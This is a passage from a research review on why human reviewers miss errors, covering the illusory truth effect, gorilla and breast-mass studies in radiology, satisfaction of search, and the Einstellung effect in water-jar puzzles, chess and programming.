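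Researchers had assumed that repetition makes a false statement seem truer only when people do not know the answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this with statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". They used general norms to estimate what people knew, and also tested each participant's knowledge afterwards. Repetition raised the truth ratings even of statements that participants knew enough to reject. In a second experiment, the researchers fitted statistical models to the answers and found evidence of what they call knowledge neglect, in which people rely on how easily they process a statement even when they could use their knowledge.

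The finding has limits. A false statement can gain a few points on a rating scale without the reader coming to believe it. Researchers are also still discussing whether people use ease or knowledge first, and *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revisits the model in which ease comes first. The most relevant paper for reviewers, *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020), reports that people can avoid the effect by attending to accuracy when they first meet a claim. A reviewer who checks a figure when it first appears may therefore be less vulnerable than one who reads the whole draft for its argument and checks the facts later.

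### Names, doses and citations

A wrong detail is probably hardest for a reviewer to catch when it is of the right type, such as a drug from the same class as the correct one, a dose in the usual units but ten times too large, or a citation to a well-known researcher in the field who never made the claim. Each fits its sentence as Moses fits a sentence about the ark. A reviewer would catch a dose in kilometres or a citation to a novelist much more easily.

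This is an inference from experiments on short questions and statements, mostly about general knowledge. Doses are the most speculative example, because most of the wrong terms in these experiments were words, such as names, rather than quantities. Unlike the participants, reviewers can look things up, but they will do so only if something prompts them to.

A 1987 experiment by Baker and Wagner comes somewhat closer to document review. Participants read short expository paragraphs and underlined any false information. Büttner reports that they caught 80% of the errors in main clauses but 69% of those in subordinate clauses. A false detail may therefore be harder to spot when the sentence presents it as background to another point.

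Partial matching should work the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the sentence, so on this account its effect depends on how many of a draft's errors are close substitutes.

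## Why radiologists overlook what they are not searching for

Readers accept Moses on the ark because the name fits. People can also miss something that doesn't fit at all if they are busy looking for something else, which is called inattentional blindness. In the most famous demonstration, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to watch a video of a ball game and count the passes between teammates. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the middle of the game.

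What people attend to affects what they notice. In one experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, participants counted how often either the black or the white squares on a screen bounced off the edges. For most of them, an extra shape crossed the screen for five seconds. When it was the same colour as the squares they were tracking, 29% said they had not noticed it, compared with 87% when it was the other colour.

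### A gorilla in a lung scan

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested whether people who search images for a living would do any better. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in the CT scans of five patients. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices that the reader scrolls through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last patient's scan. It appeared on five consecutive slices out of 239, fading in until it was fully visible and then fading out (Hughes, 2013, *When Experts Go Blind*). Twenty radiologists (83%) did not report it.

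An eye tracker recorded where the radiologists looked. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a review of 14 studies, reports that more than half of those who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. They most likely failed to perceive it, because a radiologist is unlikely to have noticed a gorilla and explained it away, or to have kept quiet when the researchers asked three increasingly specific questions about it. The others may never have looked at it.

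The researchers gave the same task to 25 people with no medical training. None of them noticed the gorilla, and they found 12% of the nodules, compared with 55% for the radiologists. Hults and colleagues point out that only four of the 49 people in the study noticed the gorilla, which is too few to compare the groups and conclude that training helps people notice it.

A much larger study had a similar result but a weaker method. De Cassai and colleagues asked 699 anaesthetists and residents to assess five simulated patients before surgery. The last patient's chest X-ray had a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart, and only 34 participants (4.9%) reported it. But the survey asked only for comments on the case, so some participants may have seen the gorilla and not mentioned it.

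### A breast mass instead of a gorilla

Radiologists also miss real anomalies, which may be better evidence about their work than missing a gorilla. In an older study that Hughes mentions, about 60% of radiologists who read chest X-rays of a patient with a missing collarbone did not notice that it was gone. A missing bone may be a special case, because there is nothing to see unless the radiologist thinks of checking for it. But in a study that Hults and colleagues cite, only about a quarter of the initial reports on a CT scan mentioned an extra rib, although some radiologists may have seen it and thought it not worth mentioning.

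Radiologists who search for one disease must also report any other significant problem they come across (Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe, 2020, *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*). By one estimate, such incidental findings appear on about a quarter of diagnostic images. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested whether radiologists would miss an incidental finding that could threaten a patient's life.

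In one study, 50 radiologists, half of them residents, were asked to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm in seven chest scans. The last scan, from a real patient, showed nodules, enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times as wide as the smallest nodules they were asked to mark. The radiologists then answered four yes/no questions, starting with whether the last scan had seemed different and ending with direct questions about breast cancer and enlarged lymph nodes. Thirty-three (66%) said there were no signs of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said there were no signs of enlarged lymph nodes.

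Because the last two questions were direct, reluctance to speak up probably explains few of these misses. The questions may even have prompted some radiologists to claim more than they had seen. Two of the 17 who answered yes when asked about breast cancer had said they noticed no other medically relevant findings in that scan.

The radiologists probably missed the mass at an earlier stage than Drew and colleagues' radiologists missed the gorilla. The mass was outside the chest wall, whereas the gorilla was inside the lung, where Drew's radiologists were searching. Those who missed the mass looked at it for an average of half a second, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who reported it. Viewing times varied widely in both groups, and the statistical evidence for a difference is weak, but many of those who missed the mass may hardly have looked at it. The lymph nodes were inside the chest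 wall, which may be why fewer radiologists missed them.

### Narrow and broad instructions

In a second study, Williams and colleagues showed 30 other radiologists the same scan and a normal one. Instead of marking nodules, the radiologists ticked whatever they saw on a list that included lung nodules, a breast mass, enlarged lymph nodes and pneumonia. Only one missed the breast mass and three missed the lymph nodes. None reported either problem in the normal scan.

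This result shows that radiologists can easily recognise the mass when they look for it. It does not isolate the effect of the instruction, because other things changed too. The list named both findings, and the radiologists read two scans instead of seven and worked online on their own computers.

In *Inattentional blindness in radiology*, Lavender and Greer (2024) repeated the first study with 32 radiologists in Guangzhou, China, using the same seven scans. After each scan, 18 of the radiologists completed a short checklist on whether they had followed their usual search patterns, checked their blind spots and searched to their own satisfaction. The checklist did not name any disease.

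| Study | Task | Missed breast mass | Missed lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, first study | Mark lung nodules | 66% | 30% |
| Lavender and Greer | Mark lung nodules | 79% | 50% |
| Lavender and Greer | Mark lung nodules, then answer general checklist | 78% | 42% |
| Williams and colleagues, second study | Tick findings on a list naming both | 3% | 10% |

The high miss rate for the breast mass therefore does not depend on one group of radiologists. It is less certain whether a checklist of this kind helps, because Lavender and Greer recruited only 32 of the 128 participants they had planned for, and most of those were residents. After the last scan, 16 of the 18 radiologists answered on the checklist that they had checked their blind spots, and 17 that they were satisfied with their search, yet 14 of them had missed the mass.

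A cleaner test would keep the images and questions the same and change only what the radiologist expects. Williams and other colleagues came close in a study of abdominal scans, which Hults and colleagues review. Williams's team told some radiologists that the patients were liver donors and others that they were kidney donors. The radiologists, who were also told to report anything concerning, searched the organ being donated more thoroughly but did not find significantly more of the abnormalities in it than in the other organ. A hint about where to look may therefore do less harm than an instruction to look for one thing, although the radiologists found only 44% of the abnormalities overall.

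Hults and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 73 surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation with a swab and a suture in view. Some had to count the movements of two instruments and the others just watched. Only 8% of those counting noticed the swab, which was at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of the others. About 90% of each group noticed the suture in the centre. Everyone saw the same operation, so the task must have made the difference. But counting takes up attention as well as directing it, so this result does not show that expectation was responsible.

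Researchers have not settled how much of inattentional blindness comes from a lack of attention and how much from a lack of expectation (Rensink, 2025, *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*). Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A salient, expected target in an unexpected setting can produce inattentional blindness* that people can miss even a conspicuous target that they expect and are looking for.

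The effect of a specific search also seems to occur outside the laboratory, in scans of hospital patients. Garg and colleagues studied the MRI scans of 60 patients with known brain lesions. Neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed the lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. This comparison does not measure how many false alarms a specific search would produce in patients without lesions.

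### What a narrow search is good for

Hughes objects to calling the gorilla result frightening. She argues that selective attention makes radiologists useful, and that those who noticed the gorilla would have been concentrating less on finding cancer. Her point is a serious one because radiologists have so much to look at. In the University of Utah's *Missing the radiological forest for the trees*, William Auffermann, a radiologist who worked on the breast-mass study, says that a chest scan may contain about 500 images and that a radiologist may read 20 to 30 such scans in a day. His colleague Megan Mills adds that knowing why a doctor ordered a scan makes the search much more manageable. Williams and colleagues cite a review that found that clinical information helps radiologists detect the abnormalities it points to.

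However, the breast-mass study shows no sign of the trade-off that Hughes describes. The radiologists who noticed the mass found 60% of the nodules, and those who missed it found 58%. But this compares different radiologists, so a radiologist who deliberately searched more broadly might still find fewer nodules. Broader searches can also turn up harmless findings, which may lead to further tests that patients do not need.

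### Who notices

Williams and colleagues could not predict which radiologists would miss the breast mass. Those who reported it had an average of 12.8 years' experience, compared with 12.1 for those who missed it. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than other radiologists. The statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference between the two groups in years of experience or in skill at finding nodules. The results were inconclusive for the number of scans read each week. Those who noticed the mass read an average of 55 chest scans a week and those who missed it read 33, but that gap could easily be chance in a group of 50.

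In studies of other professions, experts sometimes noticed unexpected things more often than novices and sometimes less often. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But when medical students and anaesthetists watched a video of a simulated operation, 83% of the students noticed that the patient's head moved, compared with 42% of the anaesthetists. In the 14 studies that Ekelund and colleagues analysed, it made no notable difference whether the unexpected thing was relevant to the experts' field. The combined evidence therefore does not support the idea that expertise helps people notice things that matter to their work, such as guns, and makes them more likely to miss things that usually do not.

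General tests of attention and ability also do not identify who will notice. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 groups of participants, mostly outside medicine. It found little sign that people with better working memory, reasoning or control of attention were more likely to notice unexpected objects. The same abilities do predict how well people divide their attention between things they know about. Williams and colleagues did not give their radiologists such tests.

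This difference is one reason Hults and colleagues want a strict definition. They count a miss as inattentional blindness only if the object was entirely unexpected and had nothing to do with the task. Radiologists know that a chest scan sometimes shows other diseases, so they may have kept some attention free for a breast mass. Those who noticed the lymph nodes may also have started to look for other problems. On this view, the study may have measured divided attention rather than inattentional blindness. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, but hospitals could select or train people who divide their attention well, while they have no known way to select people who notice the unexpected.

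### Whether people who report nothing saw nothing

Almost every study of inattentional blindness gives each participant only one chance to notice an unexpected object, because once a researcher has asked about it, the participant will look for it. A single trial can't show whether a particular radiologist would miss the next incidental finding, and the results may depend heavily on the image. All the breast-mass percentages above come from one patient's scan. The radiologists also read it without a patient history, knowing that no one's health was at stake, and after several scans in which they had looked only for nodules. That repeated search may have narrowed their attention more than a normal working day would.

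People who say they noticed nothing may still have seen something. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, participants who denied noticing an extra line still tended to guess its position correctly. Even the 204 participants in one experiment who were highly confident that they hadn't noticed it did better than chance as a group (d' = 0.34). In another experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds. Participants who denied noticing it guessed its colour and shape slightly better than chance (d' = 0.12 and 0.23), but did no better than chance at guessing which side it had been on.

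These effects are small and describe groups, not individuals. One reviewer of the paper called its conclusion modest and connected it with poor methods of collecting reports after the event. The participants were members of the public doing simple tasks on a screen. No one has yet run the same test on radiologists, for example by telling them a scan contained a mass and asking which side it was on. If they could answer better than chance, part of the problem would be that they had some information about the mass but too little to trust, and a second look might recover some of what they missed.

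### Missing the next finding after the first

Finding one abnormality can also make a radiologist more likely to miss another in the same image. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search, and it may account for up to a third of some kinds of reading error, according to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. Unlike in the breast-mass result, the radiologist is usually looking for the thing they miss. Wolfe, Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, add that the second abnormality is typically the same type as the first, such as another fracture, whereas an incidental finding is a different type and may be the only abnormality in the image.

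The term "satisfaction of search" comes from a 1960s theory that radiologists feel satisfied after the first finding and stop searching too soon. Berbaum and colleagues tested this around 1990 by taking chest X-rays that already showed an abnormality and adding an artificial nodule to half of them. Radiologists missed the original abnormality more often when the nodule was there, but they spent just as long on the image. In a later study of CT scans, however, adding a nodule reduced the time readers spent on the other slices by 12 seconds.

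Two other theories explain how radiologists could miss the second abnormality while still searching. One is that the first finding prepares them to look for more of the same. In simulated baggage searches, people missed fewer second targets when the second resembled the first, but they missed some even when the two were identical. The other theory is that the first finding uses up attention and memory. People missed fewer second targets when researchers removed the first from the screen as soon as it was found. Eye tracking also suggests that early stopping isn't the whole explanation. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed.

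Finding one abnormality can affect a radiologist's criterion for reporting others as well as their sensitivity to them. In early studies with X-ray film, radiologists correctly reported fewer other abnormalities after the first but raised just as many false alarms, so they had become worse at telling abnormal from normal. In later studies with digital images, false alarms fell too, which suggests that radiologists had become more reluctant to report anything else. Nobody has explained why the results changed.

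The newest evidence revives the original theory. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, had 60 members of the public look for ghostly faces in photographs of forests. Each photograph came in three versions, with an obvious face, a faint face or both. People found the faint face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% of the time when the obvious face was there too. When they missed the faint face, they gave up after 16.5 seconds if it was alone, but after 12.8 seconds if they had found the obvious face.

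Earlier studies often exaggerated the effect by counting only the images in which people found the obvious target first. That leaves out images in which the faint target was easy enough to find first, so the remaining ones are harder than average. Hollingworth and colleagues therefore calculated how often people should find the faint face in the remaining images if the obvious one had no effect:

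expected rate = p × f / (p × f + 1 − p)

Here p is the share of faint faces that people found when there was no other face (0.58), and f is how often they found the obvious face first when they found both (about 0.88). The expected rate is about 55%, but the actual rate was 46%, so the effect is real but smaller than comparing 46% directly with 58% would suggest.

The researchers also tested 18 radiologists, who found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50% of those that appeared with an obvious face. This group was smaller than the researchers thought necessary for a reliable result. Among the 60 members of the public, those who searched longer after finding an obvious face showed less of the effect, but the correlation was modest (r = −0.32), so search time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people. All participants had to average no more than 30 seconds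 per photograph, and an earlier study in which radiologists stopped sooner also had a 30-second limit. Early stopping may therefore matter most under time pressure, while the other two causes operate even without it.

If the same thing happens with documents, a reviewer who has just found an obvious mistake may be more likely to miss a subtle one in the same passage. Subtle mistakes would then be harder to catch in rough drafts, which contain more obvious ones, than in polished drafts. But findings from scans and forest photographs may well not apply to prose, where reviewers usually expect several errors and have less reason to stop at the first.

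## The Einstellung effect in puzzles, chess and programming

Finding one solution to a problem can keep a person from seeing a better one, just as finding one abnormality can make a radiologist miss another. This is called the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. The first solution often works, so a person who stops there may have made no error. The effect therefore matters more to someone checking a draft if it hides faults than if it hides only improvements.

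### Luchins's water jars

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins made the effect famous in 1942 with a set of arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver has three unmarked jars and must work out how to measure a certain amount of water. In the first puzzle, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. With the jars labelled A, B and C, the rule is B − A − 2C.

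That rule solves all five practice problems. The test problems look the same, but a shorter method solves them too, and in one case the shorter method is the only one that works:

| Problem | A | B | C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First practice problem | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| Test 1 | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| Test 2 | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
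| Extinction problem | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |
| Test 3 | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| Test 4 | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C |

The extinction problem gets its name because Luchins included it to break the habit. *Einstellungs-Effekte* (Luchins and Luchins, 1996) reprints the results for 79 Brooklyn College students from the 1942 study. The students used the long method in 82% of their answers to the first two test problems, and 56% of them then failed the extinction problem. They still used the long method in 64% of their answers to the last two problems.

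*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that only 5% of people who skipped the practice problems failed the extinction problem. It puts the failure rate after practice at 64%, not 56%. Luchins later tested thousands of people of all ages. *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) mentions a group of college freshmen who used the long method for 77% of their answers to the first two test problems.

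Shulman also saw a weakness in the task. Someone who knows the long method can apply it in a few seconds, and looking for a shortcut would probably take longer, so using the long method on the ordinary test problems may be sensible. The extinction problem is better evidence because the long method doesn't solve it.

Even so, failing the extinction problem didn't necessarily mean missing an error. The familiar rule gives 42 when the target is 25, and many of the people who failed said that the problem had no solution. They could evidently tell that the rule didn't work, but they couldn't think of another method.

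### Practice, time pressure and warnings

Luchins believed that one practice problem had as much effect as several. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this with 81 students, who solved between none and 40 practice problems before the test:

| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
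| Used short method on tests 1 and 2 | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used short method on tests 3 and 4 | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Each group had only about 14 students, so the individual percentages are rough, but the overall decline is clear. One practice problem was enough to make most students overlook the shortcut. It took much more practice to make students fail the extinction problem. After five practice problems, the number Luchins used, every student still solved it.

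Luchins and Luchins also found weaker effects in later students than in those of 1942. They compared the 1942 group with 54 newer students who had also used the standard rule on the last two practice problems. The newer students used the long method for 56% of their answers to the first two test problems, and only 14% failed the extinction problem. Luchins and Luchins suggest that the effect was weaker because more of the newer students were studying mathematics or engineering, schools relied less on drill, and some students may have heard of the puzzle. The last reason cannot explain Crooks and McNeil's result, because they excluded anyone who knew of the puzzle.

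Professionals have usually practised their methods far more than 40 times, which might make them very prone to the effect. But unlike Crooks and McNeil's students, they have also seen those methods fail. The jar experiments can't show which kind of experience matters more.

Time pressure seems to make the effect stronger. In the 1996 paper, 18 students who had 100 seconds for each problem used the long method for 61% of their answers to the first two test problems, compared with 42% for 18 students who had 150 seconds. The two groups came from different colleges, so time may not be the only reason for the gap. However, Shulman describes several earlier studies, including one by Luchins, in which people with less time or more stress were more likely to keep using the long method.

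In one variation, Luchins told people "Don't be blind" before the test problems. More than half then found the shorter solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). That is a much larger share than among the original students, though many people evidently still missed it. The warning also implies that there is something to find, which a reviewer checking a real draft can't know.

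Other attempts to prevent the effect were generally quite ineffective, according to an account of the task published by Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for experiments. In a 1950 attempt, Luchins and Luchins gave people real jars and liquid instead of numbers on paper. Shulman reports that this did little to weaken the habit, which the researchers blamed on people's attitudes to arithmetic and to problem solving in general.

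### A familiar checkmate that hides a shorter one

Chess is a better test of the effect in experts than jar puzzles are, because it has real experts whose ratings measure their skill precisely. The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma found the effect in chess players in 1990. When a position contained a familiar solution and a better one, six players chose the familiar one 67% of the time and the better one 11%. When he moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, six similar players found the better one 69% of the time.

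Saariluoma had asked his players to answer as fast as possible, so they had little reason to look further. He also did not check whether the players who missed the better solution were able to find it. Bilalić and colleagues dealt with both problems. They gave 34 experts unlimited time, asked them for the shortest way to win, and had them think aloud.

The position allowed a smothered mate, a famous sequence that good players learn early. The attacker sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's only escape square, and a knight then gives checkmate. The smothered mate took five moves, but a less familiar checkmate took only three. Players who missed the shorter one then saw a control position, in which a black bishop stood on a different square. The smothered mate no longer worked there, but the three-move checkmate did.

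The researchers gave the control position to 24 weaker players as well. In the table, skill is the number of standard deviations above the average rated player:

| Players | Skill | Found shorter mate with familiar one present | Found it with familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
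| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

All the experts who missed the three-move checkmate found it once the smothered mate was no longer possible, so they had the knowledge they needed. Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed searched for a median of eight or nine seconds before giving up, and those who succeeded found the shorter mate in seven to ten seconds. Giving up early therefore doesn't explain why some failed, although a much longer search might have helped them.

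Bilalić and colleagues measured how much the familiar solution hurt players' performance by finding weaker players who did about as well without it. International Masters who could see the smothered mate did about as well as Class A players who could not. The same was true of Masters and Class B players, and of Candidate Masters and Class C players. In each case the two groups were three standard deviations apart in skill.

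One standard deviation is 200 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, so the loss was about 600 points. The Elo formula shows how large that is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is how many rating points weaker a player is than the opponent, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With d = 600, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 31.6), or about 0.03, so the weaker player would score about three points in 100 games.

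The estimate from this one position is rough. The groups had only 6 to 11 players each, and the matching results of Candidate Masters and Class C players are weak evidence, because nobody in either group found the shorter checkmate. But a second experiment gave a similar result. In it, 36 other experts had five minutes to find the best move in each of several positions. On the four hardest, International Masters and Grand Masters found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Weaker players who saw versions without the familiar solution found it 91%, 66% and 47% of the time.

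The familiar solution can keep distracting players after it stops working. In a later review, Bilalić and colleagues report that experts who had seen the position with both checkmates took an average of 78 seconds to solve the control position, compared with 37 seconds for equally strong players who had not seen the two-checkmate position.

Other experts greatly underestimated the effect. The researchers showed both checkmates to 12 strong players and asked how many people at each level would find the shorter one. The players predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters and 74% of Masters would find it, but only 0% and 18% did. Someone who already knows what a reviewer missed could easily make the same mistake and blame the miss on carelessness.

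### Why the strongest players did better

All six Grand Masters found the three-move checkmate. Bilalić and colleagues estimated that in this position each 100-point drop in rating cut the odds of finding it by a factor of 3.67. In the second experiment the factor was 1.82.

Stronger players more often saw the best move straight away. International Masters and Grand Masters did so 50% of the time, Masters 25% and Candidate Masters 9%. Stronger players were also better at finding the best move after first thinking of another idea. In three of the four hard positions, the top group found it in 11 of 12 such cases, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

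The researchers conclude that the way to avoid inflexible thinking is to gain more expertise. They argue that the best players have met the rarer patterns often enough to recall them within seconds. If so, these players escape the effect because they know the better solution well, and they might have no such advantage with an idea that was new to them. Difficulty also matters. In the second experiment, every Candidate Master found the best move in an easier fifth position despite the familiar alternative.

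A third experiment tested the opposite problem, in which a familiar objection keeps players from seeing a good solution. Twelve specialists in a particular line of play saw three similar positions. In the first, a well-known plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a square where it spoiled the plan, and all the players correctly rejected the plan. In the third, the bishop was on the same square, but a knight was on a different one, so the plan worked again. Four of the five Grand Masters realised this, but none of the seven weaker players did.

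Most of the players had thought of the plan and dismissed it. A reviewer who did the same would reject sound work because it resembled something that had failed before. The Einstellung effect can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed errors, though the evidence for false alarms comes from a single chess position and a small group of players.

### Where the players looked

Eye tracking gives some idea of how the familiar solution hides the better one. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes five Candidate Masters whose eyes stayed on the familiar win, and none of them found the shorter checkmate. A similar group who saw only the control position looked equally at first at the squares that mattered to the three-move checkmate and those that did not, then turned to the important squares shortly before announcing the solution.

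Bilalić and colleagues explain the result as a loop:

1. The player recognises a familiar situation, which brings to mind a body of knowledge about how to deal with it.
2. That knowledge directs attention to the features that matter to the familiar solution, and away from the rest.
3. The player therefore notices mainly things that fit the solution, and it seems more and more clearly right.

The player is unaware of this and feels open-minded. When the researchers revealed that the shorter checkmate had been there all along, one player insisted the position must have been different. Asking reviewers whether they considered alternatives may be no more reliable than asking them where they looked.

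The loop is plausible, but the eye movements alone do not prove it. A player who cannot think of anything else may well look back at the only promising squares, so the gaze could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The two checkmates also began with the same queen move, so players had to imagine the board after that move before the solutions diverged.

### When the familiar move is a blunder

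In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) separated the two solutions more clearly by putting the best move in a different part of the board from the familiar one. They also varied how good the familiar move was. In one problem it was good but not the best, and in the other three it was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened the player's position. All four problems resembled well-known checkmates, but the checkmate did not quite work in any of them.

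The participants were 17 experts and 17 club players without ratings, whom the researchers call novices. They had up to three minutes to choose a move in each problem, and the researchers included eight unrelated problems to disguise the purpose of the experiment. When the familiar move was good, 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose it. When it was a blunder, no experts chose it, and most novices avoided it too.

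The eye movements followed the same pattern. Players who chose the good but inferior move kept looking at that corner of the board until they answered. The nine experts who found the best move gradually turned to other areas, as did both groups when the familiar move was a blunder. Sheridan and Reingold caution against measuring only how long players look at an area, because the successful experts often glanced back at the familiar corner, apparently to work out how the best move would affect the pieces there.

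Sheridan and Reingold think a blunder helps players overcome the Einstellung effect because working through it shows them that it fails, which gives them a reason to try something else. Players don't get that feedback from a move that is good but not the best. Two of the eight experts who chose the inferior move had not ruled out that it led to checkmate. It did not, but the move was good enough that they didn't discover their mistake.

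Only one problem in this study had a familiar move that was good but not the best, so that problem may have differed from the others in some other way. Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment also includes a counterexample, a position where the familiar move allowed the opponent to force a win. Only 13% of Candidate Masters found the best move there, and even among International Masters and Grand Masters, 25% missed it. When the familiar move is a blunder, this seems to help players find the best move only if they can see why the familiar one fails.

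The effect is less worrying for reviewers in one respect, because they can report an error once they see that the draft's solution fails, and need a better solution only if they want to suggest an improvement. Sheridan and Reingold's experts were very good at rejecting bad moves, even when the moves looked familiar. In the extinction problem, people could also tell that the rule gave the wrong amount, even when they had nothing to replace it with.

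The effect is more likely to hide an error when the solution still appears to work. A program may pass all its tests but handle a rare input wrongly, or a statistical analysis may use the wrong method and still give a believable figure. The reviewer then gets no more feedback than the chess players who chose the good but inferior move.

The effect can also lead people to miss false claims that no better option exists. The smothered mate was a sound way to win, but the players who called it the shortest were wrong. Similarly, a report could wrongly call a suitable supplier the cheapest, and a reviewer who checked only whether the supplier was suitable would miss the error.

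### Fixation in programming

Programmers often start from existing material, such as old code or a list of requirements. In *Is Query Reuse Potentially Harmful?*, Allen and Parsons (2010) studied people who adapted existing database queries, which are instructions for retrieving information. Participants tended to stay too close to the original query and keep parts that did not suit the new task. In one way, this is more relevant to review than the chess results, because participants made actual errors rather than just missing an improvement. Allen and Parsons attribute the errors to anchoring, in which people start from a given answer and adjust it too little. Anchoring need not involve the biased search that Bilalić and colleagues describe, though both could happen at once.

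Stated requirements can narrow a design in a similar way. In *Requirements Fixation* (2014), Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve gave 42 people the same list of desired features for a piece of software. They called the features "requirements" for one group and "ideas" for the other, and the "requirements" group produced less original designs. Only the wording differed, so the experiment isolates the cause well. But a less original design is not necessarily worse, and treating requirements as binding is often part of a designer's job.

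Routine work on a computer seems to produce similar slips. Bilalić and colleagues cite a 1989 book by Singley and Anderson, which reports that most of the errors experts made with a text editor came from applying a well-practised sequence of commands where it did not fit.

AI coding tools could plausibly have the same effect, since a programmer may see a working suggestion before thinking of their own solution. The chess experiments suggest a way to test this. Researchers would give some programmers a suggestion that works but is slow, others a version that visibly fails, and the rest no suggestion. If those with the slow suggestion found a faster solution least often, that would indicate that the suggestion had kept them from seeing it. To study missed errors as well, researchers could plant a security flaw in the working version and count how many programmers reported it. To compare AI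 suggestions with human ones, they would need to show programmers the same code, labelled as written by either an AI or a person.

We have direct evidence of the Einstellung effect in people who solve puzzles or choose chess moves, and the query experiment gives direct evidence about people who adapt existing work. All of this evidence applies only by analogy to people who review finished work.

### How the effect could reach a reviewer

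A reviewer usually has to understand a draft's approach before checking it. That understanding could then keep the reviewer from seeing a better approach, as the smothered mate did for the chess players. Suppose a report explains a fall in sales by a rise in price. The reviewer checks the price data, the dates and the calculation, all of which matter to that explanation. A competitor's new product might explain the fall better, but those checks wouldn't lead the reviewer to it. Even a reviewer who then looks for other explanations may think only of variations on the first, such as a different estimate of how buyers respond to price.

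Bilalić and McLeod describe a similar danger when a doctor takes over a patient from a colleague. The first doctor's diagnosis can make the second overlook details that contradict it, because accepting a diagnosis is easier than reconsidering the whole case. They offer this as an illustration and have not tested it themselves. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the effect may also contribute to satisfaction of search in radiology.

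Reviewing also differs from playing chess in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. The players thought of the smothered mate themselves, whereas a reviewer gets the solution from someone else and may be more willing to doubt it. Reviewers usually have more than a few seconds to look for alternatives. But a draft contains reasons for its approach and omits the material that would support another, while a chess player can always see the whole board. Comments from an AI tool during code review could direct a reviewer's attention in the same way as the draft.

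Researchers could test this directly by adapting the control position. One group of reviewers would see a problem and a draft that solves it in a familiar but flawed way, while another group would see only the problem and the source material. If the second group found the better approach more often, the draft must have kept some of the first group from finding it. The advice to form an independent view before reading a draft is based on the same reasoning.

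On this account, the Einstellung effect depends on how familiar a draft's approach is and whether it appears to work, not on whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A rough human draft whose method visibly breaks down gives the reviewer a reason to look for another approach, while a competent draft with a conventional method may not.

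## Why rare errors are missed more often

A reviewer's expectations also depend on how often errors have turned up before. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search displays that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, even though they could look at each display for as long as they liked.

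Fleck and Mitroff found much the same in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Ten people looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. They missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays had one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in 50 did. This happened even though the researchers had told them that tools would be rare and that they should resist answering "absent" automatically.

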